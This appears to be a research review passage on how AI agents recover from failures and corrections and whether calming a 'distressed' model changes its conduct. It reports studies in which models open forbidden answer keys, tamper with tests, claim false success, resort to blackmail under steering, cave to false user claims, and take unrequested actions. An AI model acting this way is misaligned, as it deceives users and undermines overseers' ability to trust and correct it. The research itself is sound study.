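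This agrees with the gap between same-type and different-type pairs in ReInBench. It is better evidence that similarity matters, because the tasks stayed the same and only the choice of lessons changed, whereas in ReInBench the later errors differed. Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, found a related effect with lessons stored in small sets of added weights instead of text. The agent did worse with a lesson meant for another kind of task than with no lesson. But well-chosen lessons could help beyond the original case. Those learned from easier research questions raised success on harder, unseen ones by 10.5 percentage points.

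The fourth row of the table shows that keeping the whole playbook in context lowered both scores, even though the agent still received the right lessons when it failed. Ji and colleagues describe an agent that carried recovery rules from another system, ACE. It found a matching product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought anything. The result matters for ordinary conversations, where a recovery also stays in context whether or not it is relevant. A single recovery is much shorter than a playbook, so it should distract the agent less, but no program points it out when a similar failure occurs.

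Sentry doesn't isolate the effect of a single recovery, because it draws on a growing collection of recoveries, rewrites each one as a general rule and delivers the rule just when the agent needs it. The copied runs measured recovery from the current failure, and the playbook tests measured performance on whole tasks. Neither measured whether recovering from one error helped the agent recover from the next one in the same run.

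### Advice compared with a neutral message

In the copied runs, the agent received either guidance or nothing, so it might have reconsidered just because it received a message. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing advice with a neutral reminder. Agents had to create an issue and a report in an isolated copy of GitLab, a service for managing software projects, while some of their tools failed. When an agent tried to finish too early, one version of the system listed the unfinished steps and advised it how to proceed. The other only told it to take one more turn and said it could keep or change its answer.

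Compared with the neutral reminder, advice lowered GPT-4o mini's success rate by 8.3 percentage points, left GPT-4.1 mini's unchanged and raised GPT-4.1's by 1.1 points. The last two comparisons are inconclusive because some results are missing. In 20 pairs of runs, GPT-4o mini succeeded with the reminder but failed with the advice, and all 20 involved a temporary limit on requests. Each time it received the advice, the agent made no further tool calls and reported that the task was incomplete. The advice was to do this if any required step remained blocked, which may be why the agent gave up, but Gupta could not isolate the cause.

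GPT-4o mini did better with a revised policy, ending with the correct issue and report in 82 of 96 runs, compared with 72 with the neutral reminder. But the revised policy sometimes revealed information that the failed tool had not provided, so the improvement can't be attributed to the wording alone. OpenAI's Sol and a Claude model did not improve because they already completed every recoverable case. Sentry's results come mainly from a model with 9 billion parameters, and a more capable assistant may benefit much less from any recovery lesson.

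Where advice appears in the conversation can also matter. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave 13 open models identical guidance after a tool failure, but varied where it appeared and whether the failed call stayed in the history. Removing the failed call made some Llama models stop working on the task. Keeping it and adding the guidance as a new user message avoided this. A system that worked this way raised success on explicit errors in ToolMaze, a test of tool use with deliberate failures, by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on a second test.

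Woo and colleagues added the guidance to only one request. On the next turn, the model saw the original failure again without the guidance. Their experiment therefore shows how to help an agent through the current error, but not whether that help affects how it handles the next one. A user's correction, by contrast, normally stays in the conversation history.

### ReIn: one inserted plan

Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) tested an intervention closer in size to a single recovery. Their method, Reasoning Inception (ReIn), is unrelated to ReInBench. A second language model checks the conversation for known kinds of problems. If it finds one, it writes a short diagnosis and recovery plan, and the system inserts this text as if it were the start of the assistant's own reasoning. The assistant then continues by itself, with its weights and standing instructions unchanged.

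The researchers prepared 588 conversations with simulated airline and shop customers. Each began with three staged messages: a customer made a request that was ambiguous or that the service couldn't fulfill, the assistant handled it badly, and the customer complained vaguely or asked whether the service was available. ReIn then inserted its plan before the assistant's next reply. After an ambiguous request, the assistant succeeded only if it filed an internal report and achieved what the customer wanted. After an unsupported request, it had to transfer the customer to a human.

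Without ReIn, the assistants almost never succeeded after ambiguous requests and succeeded about 20% of the time after unsupported ones. ReIn substantially improved the results for both assistants, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku. It also outperformed adding the error definitions and recovery plans to the assistant's standing instructions, which again suggests that guidance works best when given at the moment of failure.

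The low baseline makes the assistants look less capable than they were. The test required an internal report, a new procedure that their instructions did not mention, so an assistant could resolve the misunderstanding, give the customer exactly what they wanted and still fail. The success rate with ReIn also remained modest in at least one setting. In three repeated tests on 27 airline conversations with ambiguous requests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with ReIn succeeded in 18.5%, 25.9% and 25.9%.

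The kind of action in the plan made a large difference. When Kim and colleagues replaced the report with a simpler step, beginning the reply with an apology, the success rate was 0% because the assistant ignored the inserted plan and followed its standing instructions. The original plan worked by directing the assistant to a reporting tool that the developers had provided. A recovery already in the history might also have little influence if it conflicts with the assistant's instructions.

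ReIn's main experiment isolates the effect of one insertion by running the same staged conversations with and without it. But the inserted text is a plan for the current failure, not a record of an earlier recovery, and the test measures how the assistant handles that failure. In a further experiment with airline customers, ReIn could insert a plan at any turn, and results improved in most scenarios. Because it could write a new plan for each new problem, this experiment can't show whether the first plan would have helped with the second problem.

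## How long does a user's correction last?

A user's correction can affect a model only while its text, or a note based on it, stays in the model's input. Even then, the agent may later undo the repair. Dokme and colleagues found that agents with a repair plan undid their own repair in 13 of 84 runs on function-calling tasks, four of 58 on telecom and banking tasks, and one of 26 in AppWorld. Ten of the 13 function-calling cases were from open-weight models. In those ten, the agent undid the repair after taking actions the user had not requested, and it repaired the problem again in only one run.

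Most of these repairs lasted, because a refunded payment stays refunded unless the agent changes it again. The error's influence on the model is harder to remove, because the text containing the error is still in the history.

### Taking back a wrong claim

In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) tested whether models return to their normal answers after a user insists on something false and then withdraws it. Each test used a multiple-choice question and one wrong option, picked at random in advance. The simulated user argued for that option three times, first as a possibility, then with some confidence, and finally as a definite fact. The user then told the model to ignore the earlier preference and answer from factual knowledge.

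Shnaidman compared the result with the same model's answer to the same question in a clean context. The hysteresis gap is the difference between the two:

hysteresis gap = P(wrong option, after the recovery attempt) − P(wrong option, clean context)

A gap of zero means that the wrong claim left no average effect on that option's probability. Subtracting the clean probability accounts for wrong options that a model might choose even when nobody argues for them.

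Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model tested, is a clear example. On 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it gave the wrong option an average probability of 0.166 in a clean context. The user's pressure raised this to 0.897, and the request to ignore the pressure lowered it to 0.665. The request removed only about a third of the increase, leaving the probability 0.499 above its clean-context level. One question asked who objectively makes the best burgers. In a clean context, the model answered that people disagree. After the pressure and the request to ignore it, the model chose McDonald's.

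The gap averaged 0.303 across seven open-weight models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) and two sets of questions, but it varied widely. Qwen2.5-7B had a gap of only 0.011 on TruthfulQA but 0.262 on MMLU-Pro, a set of harder questions from many subjects. Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of −0.058 on TruthfulQA, which means it favored the wrong option less than in a clean context.

Neutral conversations of the same length produced a gap of −0.007, so length does not explain the effect. Mentioning the wrong option had a smaller effect than arguing for it. The gap was 0.165 after a neutral mention and 0.072 after a statement that the option was wrong. But the conversations with pressure also contained the model's own replies, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the user's insistence from the effect of the model's tendency to stay consistent with those replies.

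### Which resets work

Shnaidman tried several ways to undo the pressure on all 14 combinations of model and question set.

| Recovery attempt | Earlier conversation | Combinations restored |
|---|---|---|
| User asks the model to ignore the claim | Kept | 2 of 14 |
| User admits the claim was wrong | Kept | 2 of 14 |
| System message warns about unsupported claims | Kept | 2 of 14 |
| User asks the model to verify its answer | Kept | 3 of 14 |
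| Neutral summary | Replaced | 11 of 14 |
| Restatement of the question, with the user's claims excluded | Replaced | 12 of 14 |
| Deletion | Removed | 14 of 14 |

To count as restored, the averages on five measures had to stay within 0.025 of the clean ones. A result can fail this standard and still be a large improvement. On TruthfulQA, the simple request lowered Qwen2.5-14B's probability for the wrong option from 0.933 to 0.113, which was still more than 0.025 above the clean value of 0.076.

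The perfect score for deletion is not very informative, because deleting the conversation leaves exactly the prompt that served as the clean context. The results for summaries and restatements are more informative. The summary stated that the user had discussed some options and that no user claim counted as verified evidence. Most models returned to normal with such a record in context, so they could keep some account of the conversation as long as it left out the argument for the wrong answer.

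Removing only part of the argument was less effective. In five combinations with large gaps, removing the most insistent message reduced the average gap from 0.462 to 0.408, removing the two most insistent reduced it to 0.278, and removing all three reduced it to 0.001.

Adding trusted evidence could overcome the pressure without deleting any of the conversation. When Shnaidman did this, accuracy rose from 0.368 to 0.929. The evidence came from the benchmark's own reference material or correct answers, so it largely gave the models the answers. A user who knows the right answer may not need to delete anything, but the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary search result would work as well.

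All of these models were small, and they chose a letter without reasoning first. Larger or newer assistants may recover better. But *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) found a similar pattern with video questions, in somewhat different conditions. Telling Qwen3-VL-8B to ignore its earlier answers did not help, and its accuracy fell from 58.0% to 54.7%. For two open models and GPT-4.1, removing the earlier replies worked about as well as having the user point out which answers were wrong.

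### Errors that survive a second attempt

When a model makes a mistake by itself, there is no misleading pressure to remove. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) collected 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong both initially and when the user asked it to answer again. Asking repeatedly, up to the fifth turn, corrected two of the answers. Asking only the original question in a new chat corrected none. Letting the model abstain also corrected none; it abstained on 94% of these questions, but also on 62% of the questions it had been answering correctly.

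Telling the model the correct answer fixed 75–95% of the errors, depending on the wording. Tran found much the same on a larger set of questions and with three other models, including one with 32 billion parameters. New chats fixed at most 5% of the persistent errors, while a plain statement of the answer fixed 72–92%. (The lowest figure, for Mistral-7B, drops to 55% if replies that mention the correct answer without accepting it don't count.)

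The result for new chats is partly due to the models always choosing the most probable token, which makes an identical reply more likely.

Models also readily accept wrong answers from users. In a separate comparison on 200 questions, giving the model the right answer fixed 65 errors, but simply stating a wrong answer made it abandon 77 correct ones. Telling the model it was wrong without offering another answer fixed 12 errors and made it abandon 71 correct answers. The high repair rate is therefore evidence that the model uses what the user supplies, but doesn't establish that it recognizes which answers are correct. Tran also measured only the model's next reply after the user gave the correct answer, so the rates don't show how long such a correction lasts.

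Retrieved text worked the same way. A sentence that contained the answer fixed 67–76% of persistent errors, while one that lacked it fixed 2–12%. Sentences without the answer also introduced new errors, and the four models kept only 30–78% of their previously correct answers.

### Asking whether the model is sure

Users often question an answer without knowing the right one. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) tested three follow-ups of this kind on about 5,100 mathematics problems, roughly half of which had no answer. The first asked "Are you sure?" The second repeated the model's answer and asked if it was correct. The third suggested 36, which was never the right answer.

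The table covers the problems that had an answer. The ranges show how the results varied between the three follow-ups.

| Model | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5% | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1–92.2% | up to 62.1% |

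GPT-4o and Phi-4 rarely changed their answers, so they kept their errors as well as their correct answers. DeepSeek corrected most of its errors but also abandoned many correct answers. Since 95% of its first answers were right, it had far more correct answers to lose than errors to fix. The rates for DeepSeek and Mistral should be read with some caution, because the paper's overall accuracies for them after the follow-up (37% and 40%) are too low to be consistent with these rates. The correction rates for Claude are based on only about 50 wrong answers.

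The wording mattered more when the problem had no answer. Claude had often given a number anyway. It withdrew 34–46% of these numbers after either of the first two questions, but only 13% when the user suggested 36. After that suggestion, it gave a new wrong answer in 38.6% of cases. A user who guesses at the correction can therefore get a worse result than one who only expresses doubt.

These models are old, and current assistants may not differ in the same ways. The results do show that a changed answer is weak evidence of a successful correction. If the coding assistant withdraws its sales totals when the user asks whether it is sure, the user still has to find out which totals are right.

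### When a fresh start helps

Shnaidman and Tran seem to disagree about new conversations, but they measured success differently. Shnaidman counted a model as restored if it behaved as it would have in a clean context, even if that behavior was wrong. Tran tested only questions that the model had already got wrong without any pressure.

Qwen2.5-1.5B's results on TruthfulQA show both effects. The model answered 8.8% of the questions correctly after the pressure and the request to ignore it, and 49.2% in a clean context. Deleting the conversation therefore raises its accuracy by about 40 percentage points, but the model still gets about half of the questions wrong, and a fresh start can't fix those errors. In general, starting again helps if the conversation has made an error more likely than it would be in a clean context. If the original request caused the error, sending it again restores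 the same conditions. Similarly, a small agent in an earlier experiment repeated its failed actions once the record of them was deleted.

A fresh start also discards useful work. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) took finished conversations in which the user had revealed a task bit by bit. They kept the user's messages, replaced all but the last of the model's replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final reply again. On tasks with a clear right or wrong result, this fixed 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these changes would probably have happened anyway, since repeated runs did not always give the same result. Function-calling tasks improved the most, but programming results got worse, perhaps because the earlier replies contained code that the model needed.

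Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, measured how much work it is for the user to start again. In their example, a traveler asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m.", and the assistant records this as before 6 p.m. Every flight it then proposes is wrong, and it can't tell from a rejection which of its earlier conclusions to revisit. For each thing the user might want, their method, Loci, works out which recorded conclusions would have to be wrong if the user did want it. It then drops the most suspect conclusion, checks it with the user or leaves it alone, depending on how probable the error is.

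One test of Loci used a guessing game in which Llama-3.1-8B tried to identify a hidden item through yes-or-no questions. After a failed guess, starting again took an average of 41.8 further interactions, checking the earlier conclusions one by one from the latest backward took 20.2, and Loci took 8.1. In dialogues about bookings and similar services, starting again took 3.2 interactions, slightly fewer than the simple checking methods (3.3 to 3.5), while Loci took 2.6. The assistant could recover a lost requirement in these dialogues by asking one direct question, so discarding it added few interactions.

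For the coding assistant, this suggests staying in the conversation if the user knows the correct folder and the history contains hours of good work. A new conversation makes more sense if the history is mostly failed fixes and arguments about them, and the user can describe the task again in a few lines.

### What to carry into a new conversation

The new conversation should include something the first attempt lacked, ideally the correct fact or a source that states it. If the user doesn't know the right folder, a current list of the project's files would be more useful than a general document about the project, because the list contains the answer. The user should also carry over the requirements that still apply and any checked results, such as working code.

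A correction is usually better without the wrong answer in it. Shnaidman's models favored a wrong option slightly more even after a statement that it was wrong. For example, the user could write that this month's sales file is in the November folder and that the assistant should check the file's date before reporting totals. The wrong answer may still be worth mentioning if nobody knows the right one yet. Morosini and colleagues let the restarted assistant remember which guess the user had rejected, because it might otherwise have repeated it.

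If an assistant has a memory, what a user said in an earlier chat may affect its answers in a new one. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had simulated users make doubtful claims to personal agents that write their own notes, then asked the agents related questions in a new session. The agents relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where they had saved it and 35.6% of runs where they had not. The newest models relied on the claim less often, but still did so more than twice as often when they had saved it as when they had not.

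Mao and colleagues tested one model, MiniMax-M3, to compare ways of correcting the agent before the new session. On one of the two agent systems they used, the failure rate on related questions was 36.3% with no correction. It fell to 33.6% if the user took back the claim in conversation and to 30.3% if the user asked the agent to fix or delete its note. A user who starts a new session after a bad one should therefore also check the agent's stored notes.

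### Correcting a fact and correcting a way of responding

The experiments by Shnaidman and Tran measure only corrections that give the model a fact to copy, such as the name of a folder. They don't measure corrections to how the model responds, such as "Check before you report success", which the model has to apply again at every step, including to problems that the user never mentioned.

The nearest evidence on the second kind comes from *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026), in which users added, changed and withdrew formatting rules such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Llama-3.1-8B followed 88.7% of the current rules at the first turn and 65.3% at the eighth. Part of the decline may come from having more rules to follow, since the conversations began with one or two and later had up to three at once. The model also kept following withdrawn rules in 11% of cases.

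Reminders helped or hurt depending on what they mentioned. In a separate set of conversations, the model followed withdrawn rules 14.8% of the time when each request listed only the rules in force. It followed them 38.0% of the time when the list also included the withdrawn rules under a heading that said not to follow them. If this carries over to conduct, a reminder like "report the file's date with the totals" should work better than "don't claim success like you did before", at least in small models.

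A model can also state a rule correctly and still not follow it. Varshney and Yadav trained the same model to write out the current and withdrawn rules before each reply. On familiar kinds of rules, its list was exactly right in 92% of turns, but it followed withdrawn rules more than twice as often as the model without this training. An assistant that can explain what it should have done after the path error may still fail to do it next time.

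*The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) corrected conduct more directly, by criticizing models for harmful answers. Every model acknowledged the harm and accepted the criticism within the session. In new sessions on the same day and a week later, the models behaved about as they had originally, although the paper partly assumed this because separate sessions share no text. It counted a correction as successful if the model agreed with the criticism, which is much easier to achieve than better conduct on a later task. Correction may also only partly reverse changes inside a model. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), a long conversation about chakras shifted a model's internal representations, and a final exchange in which the model criticized its own replies undid only part of the shift.

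A correction to conduct probably stops working when its text leaves the input, and it may weaken before then. The size of the effect is unknown. Nobody has measured whether one false report of success makes later false reports more likely after the user has corrected it, so Shnaidman's average gap of 0.303 is not evidence about honesty. Researchers could adapt the measure by comparing how often a model makes false reports after a correction with how often it does so in a clean context.

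When a user gets a fact wrong, it is often enough for the assistant to return to the answer it would have given without the mistake. A user who objects to how the assistant handles failure, however, wants it to do better than it normally does. Starting a new conversation removes the failed attempts and any lingering signs of distress in the replies, but it also brings back the assistant's usual habits. If the assistant tends to report success without checking, the user has to repeat the instruction to check in every new conversation.

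## Does calming a model after failure change its conduct or only its tone?

Researchers have found several ways to make a model calmer after a failure, but few experiments have tested whether its conduct also improves. In the most direct experiment, training that calmed a model also made it break fewer rules. Most of that improvement appeared even when nobody had rejected the model's work, so most of it was not specific to failure.

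"Distress" here, like composure, refers only to a model's wording.

### Rejecting every answer

*Gemma Needs Therapy*, a workshop paper, found distressed replies in Google's Gemma and Gemini models but not in other families. In the tests, which a longer version of the study describes in detail, researchers gave models number puzzles that have no solution and rejected every answer. In one puzzle, the model has to make 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100 without producing 150 at any step, and the researchers falsely told it that a solution exists. The standard puzzle conversations contained two rejections, such as "Still wrong. Think harder", and the longest contained seven. The researchers also rejected answers to ordinary requests and to simple questions, such as what the capital of France is.

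Another language model scored each reply from 0 to 10 according to its most negative statement. Only openly frustrated, angry or distressed words counted as frustration, not long or repeated attempts. A statement such as "I am confused" scored 1 or 2, and a score of 5 or above counted as high frustration. One reply from Gemma 3 27B that scored 10 broke down into sentence fragments, capital letters and 32 crying emojis. On average, 35% of this model's replies showed high frustration, compared with under 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families.

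Failing at the puzzles was not enough to produce this language. When the researchers replaced the rejections with neutral messages such as "Continue", average frustration stayed flat, at about 1.7 on the puzzles and 0.2 on ordinary requests. The model's own replies also contributed. When the researchers kept the rejections but replaced each earlier reply with a note that it had been omitted, about 14% of puzzle replies scored high for frustration by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% when the earlier replies were left in. Distressed text in the history therefore leads to more distressed text, much as failed attempts lead to further errors.

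To find out where the tendency came from, the researchers compared base models with their post-trained versions, partly by having both continue replies cut off just as the distress began. The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed similar amounts of distress. Post-training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo.

Training data could have this effect without anyone intending it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes 6,575 datasets that resemble ordinary post-training data but make a model more likely to show an unrelated behavior, such as resisting shutdown. Machine learning researchers who examined 64 datasets correctly predicted the side effect in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. We don't know whether something similar happened to Gemma 3, because the researchers who studied its distress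 had no access to its training details.

### Reassurance, examples and training

The simplest treatment is to add reassurance to the prompt. This lowered Gemma 3's mean frustration score from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of its replies still scored high.

Showing the model how to stay calm worked less well. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B a prompt with 32 examples of calm replies to complaints about failure, but the model produced negative affect. They do not explain why, though the prompt also contained 32 complaints, one for each calm reply. This is the closest test of whether pasted examples of good recoveries can make a model more composed, and it suggests that the failures in such examples can outweigh the calm responses. The result comes from an early round of tests judged by a small model, and one example might have a different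 effect from 32.

Training with preference pairs was far more effective. This method, direct preference optimization, trains a model to favor one of two replies to the same prompt. The study of Gemma 3's distress used 280 pairs, each with a calm reply and a frustrated reply from the model after its puzzle answer was rejected. The share of high-frustration replies fell from 35% to 0.3% (24.7% to 0.6% in the workshop paper), and the improvement extended to factual questions and ordinary requests. The model's scores on tests of mathematics, science and reasoning did not fall.

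Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example replies, did not reduce frustration when the examples were a varied set of calm replies. A second set, written in the manner of an enthusiastic teacher, slightly increased it. Both sets also made the model's replies longer. On one group of puzzles, the average rose from 447 words to 836 with the first set and 1,074 with the second. The researchers suggest that longer replies gave the model more opportunities to express emotion. The scoring would magnify this effect, since a single negative statement determines the score of the whole reply.

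The preference training selected replies by tone, not by how well they handled the failure. One reply it taught the model to favor scored 0 for frustration even though it included the words "I feel terrible". The same reply corrected a small addition mistake in a proposed solution but didn't point out that the solution used a number the puzzle didn't provide. A model trained to favor such replies can learn to sound steadier without learning to check its work.

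The training also prevented distress better than it reversed it. The researchers took replies that scored 7 or more, cut them off 200 tokens before the end, paraphrased them and had several models continue them. The trained model still produced high-frustration text in 38% of its continuations, less often than the original Gemma 3 and about as often as the base model. If a conversation already contains a breakdown, a clean context may therefore help more than further reassurance, as it did after user pressure.

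### Gemma 4 is calmer

In *Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma* (2026), Dhoot and Shah repeated the rejection test on Gemma 4. Its frustration still rose with each turn, and it did slightly worse than other model families, but it stayed far calmer than Gemma 3.

Dhoot and Shah also edited each model's first six replies to sound more frustrated. In later replies, Gemma 3 continued at the same level, while Gemma 4's frustration dropped sharply. On mathematics puzzles, Gemma 4's frustration stayed above its usual level but below the threshold for high frustration. Gemma 4 may have been better at ignoring distressed text in its history, or it may have treated the edited replies as something it would not have written. Dhoot and Shah could not tell what had changed between the two generations.

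Gemma 4 can also write out its reasoning before it replies. As the rejections accumulated, its replies became more frustrated while its reasoning stayed dispassionate. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, frustration rose in both the reasoning and the replies. The estimates are imprecise, but Gemma 4's remaining frustration may be mostly in how it addresses the user.

A calmer model can still cheat. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 4 31B a coding task with contradictory tests, which no legitimate program could pass, and told it not to change the tests. It tampered with them in 42% of runs. There is no matching figure for Gemma 3, so it is unclear whether Gemma 4, the calmer generation, cheats less often.

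### Seven rejections and a forbidden answer key

Jhaveri and colleagues measured both tone and conduct in Gemma 3 27B. They first created four situations, each with 12 scenarios and a matched control conversation without the source of frustration. The table shows the mean frustration in the model's final reply, on a scale of 0 to 10.

| Situation | Rejections | Frustration | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
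| Impossible puzzles | 7 | 5.83 | 3.08 |
| Ordinary requests | 4 | 4.58 | 0.33 |
| Dismissive user with changing demands | 7 | 3.17 | 1.00 |
| User in a personal crisis | 0 | 0.58 | 0.00 |

In a further 72 scenarios, the model received up to seven rejections or the same number of neutral replies, and then had a chance to misbehave. Depending on the scenario, it could claim to have solved an impossible puzzle, open a forbidden answer key, agree with a false statement or quit. It misbehaved 65% of the time after seven rejections, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies (95% confidence interval for the difference, 11 to 20 percentage points).

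Almost all of the increase came from the model opening the answer key, which it did 38 percentage points more often after rejection. In one case, it said that it had exhausted all logical approaches and would now read the file. Rejection had little effect on other kinds of misconduct and did not make the model worse at correcting arithmetic errors.

The tone of a reply was a poor guide to what the model would do next. Jhaveri and colleagues compared the frustration score with two probes, one for frustration and one for desperation, which estimate how strongly a model's internal activity represents each concept. Both probes predicted misbehavior, even after they adjusted for the number of rejections. An increase of one standard deviation in either was associated with about 31% higher odds of misbehavior. The frustration score did not predict misbehavior. The analysis needs repeating because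 it was secondary and they added some of its statistical controls along the way.

### After the subject changes

Every conversation in the table ended with the same unrelated question about a refrigerator. By then, the model's judged frustration had fallen to near zero. But Gemma 3's answers to a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure people's moods still showed more negative affect than in the control conversations.

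The questionnaire result is hard to interpret. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compared eight models' ratings of their own states with probe readings of those states. The models included Gemma 3 27B. Asking for a rating shifted the probe readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did asking about the length of the last reply. The ratings were only weakly related to the readings before the question and more closely related to those after it.

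Jhaveri and colleagues asked the same questions in the control conversations, so the questions alone can't explain the gap they found. However, the rejections and the model's own apologies were still in its context. The model may have inferred from these how an assistant in that position should answer, without having any lasting state of its own.

For a user, the more important gap is in the conduct measurements. Jhaveri and colleagues gave the model a chance to misbehave immediately after the rejections. They did not test whether changing the subject, which restored the model's tone, would also have made it less likely to open the answer key. They also did not test a genuine recovery, in which the model solves the problem and the user accepts the answer.

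### Giving both models the same conversation

Jhaveri and colleagues then trained several versions of Gemma 3. One learned from 6,000 of the model's own correct solutions to school mathematics problems, retold calmly, and from 1,500 examples in which it found and fixed a planted error. Rejection raised this version's frustration by 1.78 points less than it raised the original model's. The calm tone mattered little, since the same material in a neutral tone had a similar effect. The error-fixing examples mattered more for the model's work, because the calm version trained without them repaired fewer mistakes than the original model.

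Two other versions became about as calm. One learned the persona of a joyful assistant, and the other learned from 15,172 invented documents that described failed attempts as a normal early part of any long effort.

A calmer model writes calmer replies, which become part of its conversation history. If it goes on to behave better, the reason could be the calmer text instead of a change in how the model responds to rejection. Jhaveri and colleagues addressed this with an identical-history test. They had every trained version continue the same conversations, in which the original model had received seven rejections. Every version misbehaved less than the original model.

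They then ran the same comparison on conversations with neutral replies. If training had changed only the response to rejection, misbehavior would have fallen after rejection and stayed the same after neutral replies. The table gives all changes in percentage points relative to the original model. The middle column subtracts the change after neutral replies from the change after rejection, so a negative number means training weakened the effect of rejection itself. The last column shows the change in how often the model repaired an error planted in its reasoning.

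| Training | Misbehavior after rejection | Part specific to rejection | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm solutions and error fixing | −18.5 | −3.8 | +3.3 to +5.5 |
| Neutral solutions and error fixing | −16.3 | +2.0 | About the same |
| Calm solutions only | −11.7 | +2.6 | −2.0 to −3.2 |
| Joyful persona | −29.2 | −12.5 | −5.2 |
| Documents about failure | −39.1 | −18.7 | −22.7 |

The version in the second row misbehaved 48.4% of the time after rejection, compared with 64.7% for the original model. But its misbehavior fell by slightly more after neutral conversations. So the model had become better behaved in general, and rejection still affected it about as much as before.

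Only the last two methods clearly reduced the effect of rejection, and both damaged the model's ability to correct errors. The joyful version caught 24.5% of planted errors in complete solutions, while the original caught 40.5%. The version trained on documents about failure also flagged 21% of correct solutions as needing repair, up from 10%.

One explanation is that a model can become less sensitive to rejection by becoming less sensitive to signs of error in general. In the invented case, such an assistant might respond calmly to the complaint about last month's totals but not recheck the path. The evidence for this trade-off is thin, because it comes from one training run of each method and Jhaveri and colleagues decided to separate out the effect of rejection only after collecting the results.

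### Does this measure anything beyond style?

Skeptics can object that all of these measures track a way of writing. The frustration score does so by design, and probes may respond to emotional words in the text rather than to anything that drives behavior. *AI Welfare Is Bullshit*, a 2026 position paper that Jhaveri and colleagues discuss, makes a more general form of this objection. It argues that a developer shapes both the model and the signs by which people judge its welfare, so ordinary training can create or remove those signs, and no independent failure would reveal that the measure was wrong.

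Jhaveri and colleagues reply that they use "functional welfare" for a set of behaviors and internal signs that change together with how well the model represents itself as doing, and that they are not trying to detect a hidden feeling. The term is justified only if it helps predict what the model does. If training removes only the apologies, there was no such state to begin with, but if probe readings, tone and conduct all change together, the training has changed more than style.

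The identical-history test partly supports this reply because it rules out calmer earlier transcripts as the reason the trained models behaved better. Each model still wrote its own next message, so a difference in style could affect the probe readings for that message, but it can't explain why a model opened a forbidden file less often. However, most of the improvement also appeared after neutral conversations, so the test doesn't establish that the models behaved better because they were less distressed. Training on thousands of careful solutions could have made them calmer and, separately, more obedient.

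In *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), probes on six models perfectly separated emotional passages from neutral ones, although the passages contained no words that named the emotion. This weakens the simplest version of the objection, that probes respond only to emotional vocabulary. But a model can recognize that a passage is about a desperate situation without being any more likely to act desperately.

### Changing the internal activity directly

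Steering offers a more direct test. If activity related to desperation causes misconduct, increasing that activity should make misconduct more common, even when the conversation stays the same. Sofroniew and colleagues, at Anthropic, tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2026, after finding internal representations of 171 emotion concepts. According to Goldenberg and Gross's summary in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of cases in a simulated company without steering. The rate rose to 72% when Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened the representation of desperation and suppressed that of calm, and fell to 0% when they did the reverse. Jhaveri and colleagues cite a second result, in which steering toward desperation raised reward hacking (satisfying the test of success by cheating instead of doing the task) from 5% to 70%.

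Goldenberg and Gross accept that these representations influence what the model writes but dispute that they are emotions, even in a functional sense. In people, fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions. Goldenberg and Gross see no similar changes in the model and conclude that it has learned only concepts of emotions. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) gives this view some support, reporting a similar arrangement of emotion concepts in a base version of Gemma. Much of that arrangement was already present in the model's representations of individual tokens, before any processing of context. But whether the representation is a concept or an emotion matters little to the question of conduct, as long as changing it changes what the model does.

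Jhaveri and colleagues found that steering Gemma 3 toward desperation lowered misbehavior by 4 percentage points, about the same as steering it in a random direction. They consider this weak evidence against desperation causing misbehavior, because they steered only slightly. They also cite earlier research in which Gemma 3 27B was one of two models, out of seven, whose choices did not reliably follow hidden signals of good or bad outcomes.

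Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues' experiments on Gemma 4 suggest that the strength of steering matters. Weak steering away from desperation did not reduce cheating on the coding task, but doubling the strength reduced it from 42% to 28%. On a business task, steering along the desperation direction or a related one had no effect at the strengths they tried. The shortcut in that task was copying a competitor's work, which the instructions did not clearly forbid. The researchers suggest that this kind of pressure matters mainly when a model knows it is breaking a rule.

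They call the related direction task badness, and it represents a task going badly. To find it, they compared a model's internal activity on short stories about everyday work that was going well or badly. The stories contained no cheating or emotional language. Their clearest results come from Qwen3.6-27B, which cheated in 97% of runs on one coding task with contradictory tests. Moderate steering away from task badness reduced that rate to 39%, while steering away from desperation reduced it to 64% and steering along a random direction did not reduce it. The model still recognized that the tests were impossible to pass, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer.

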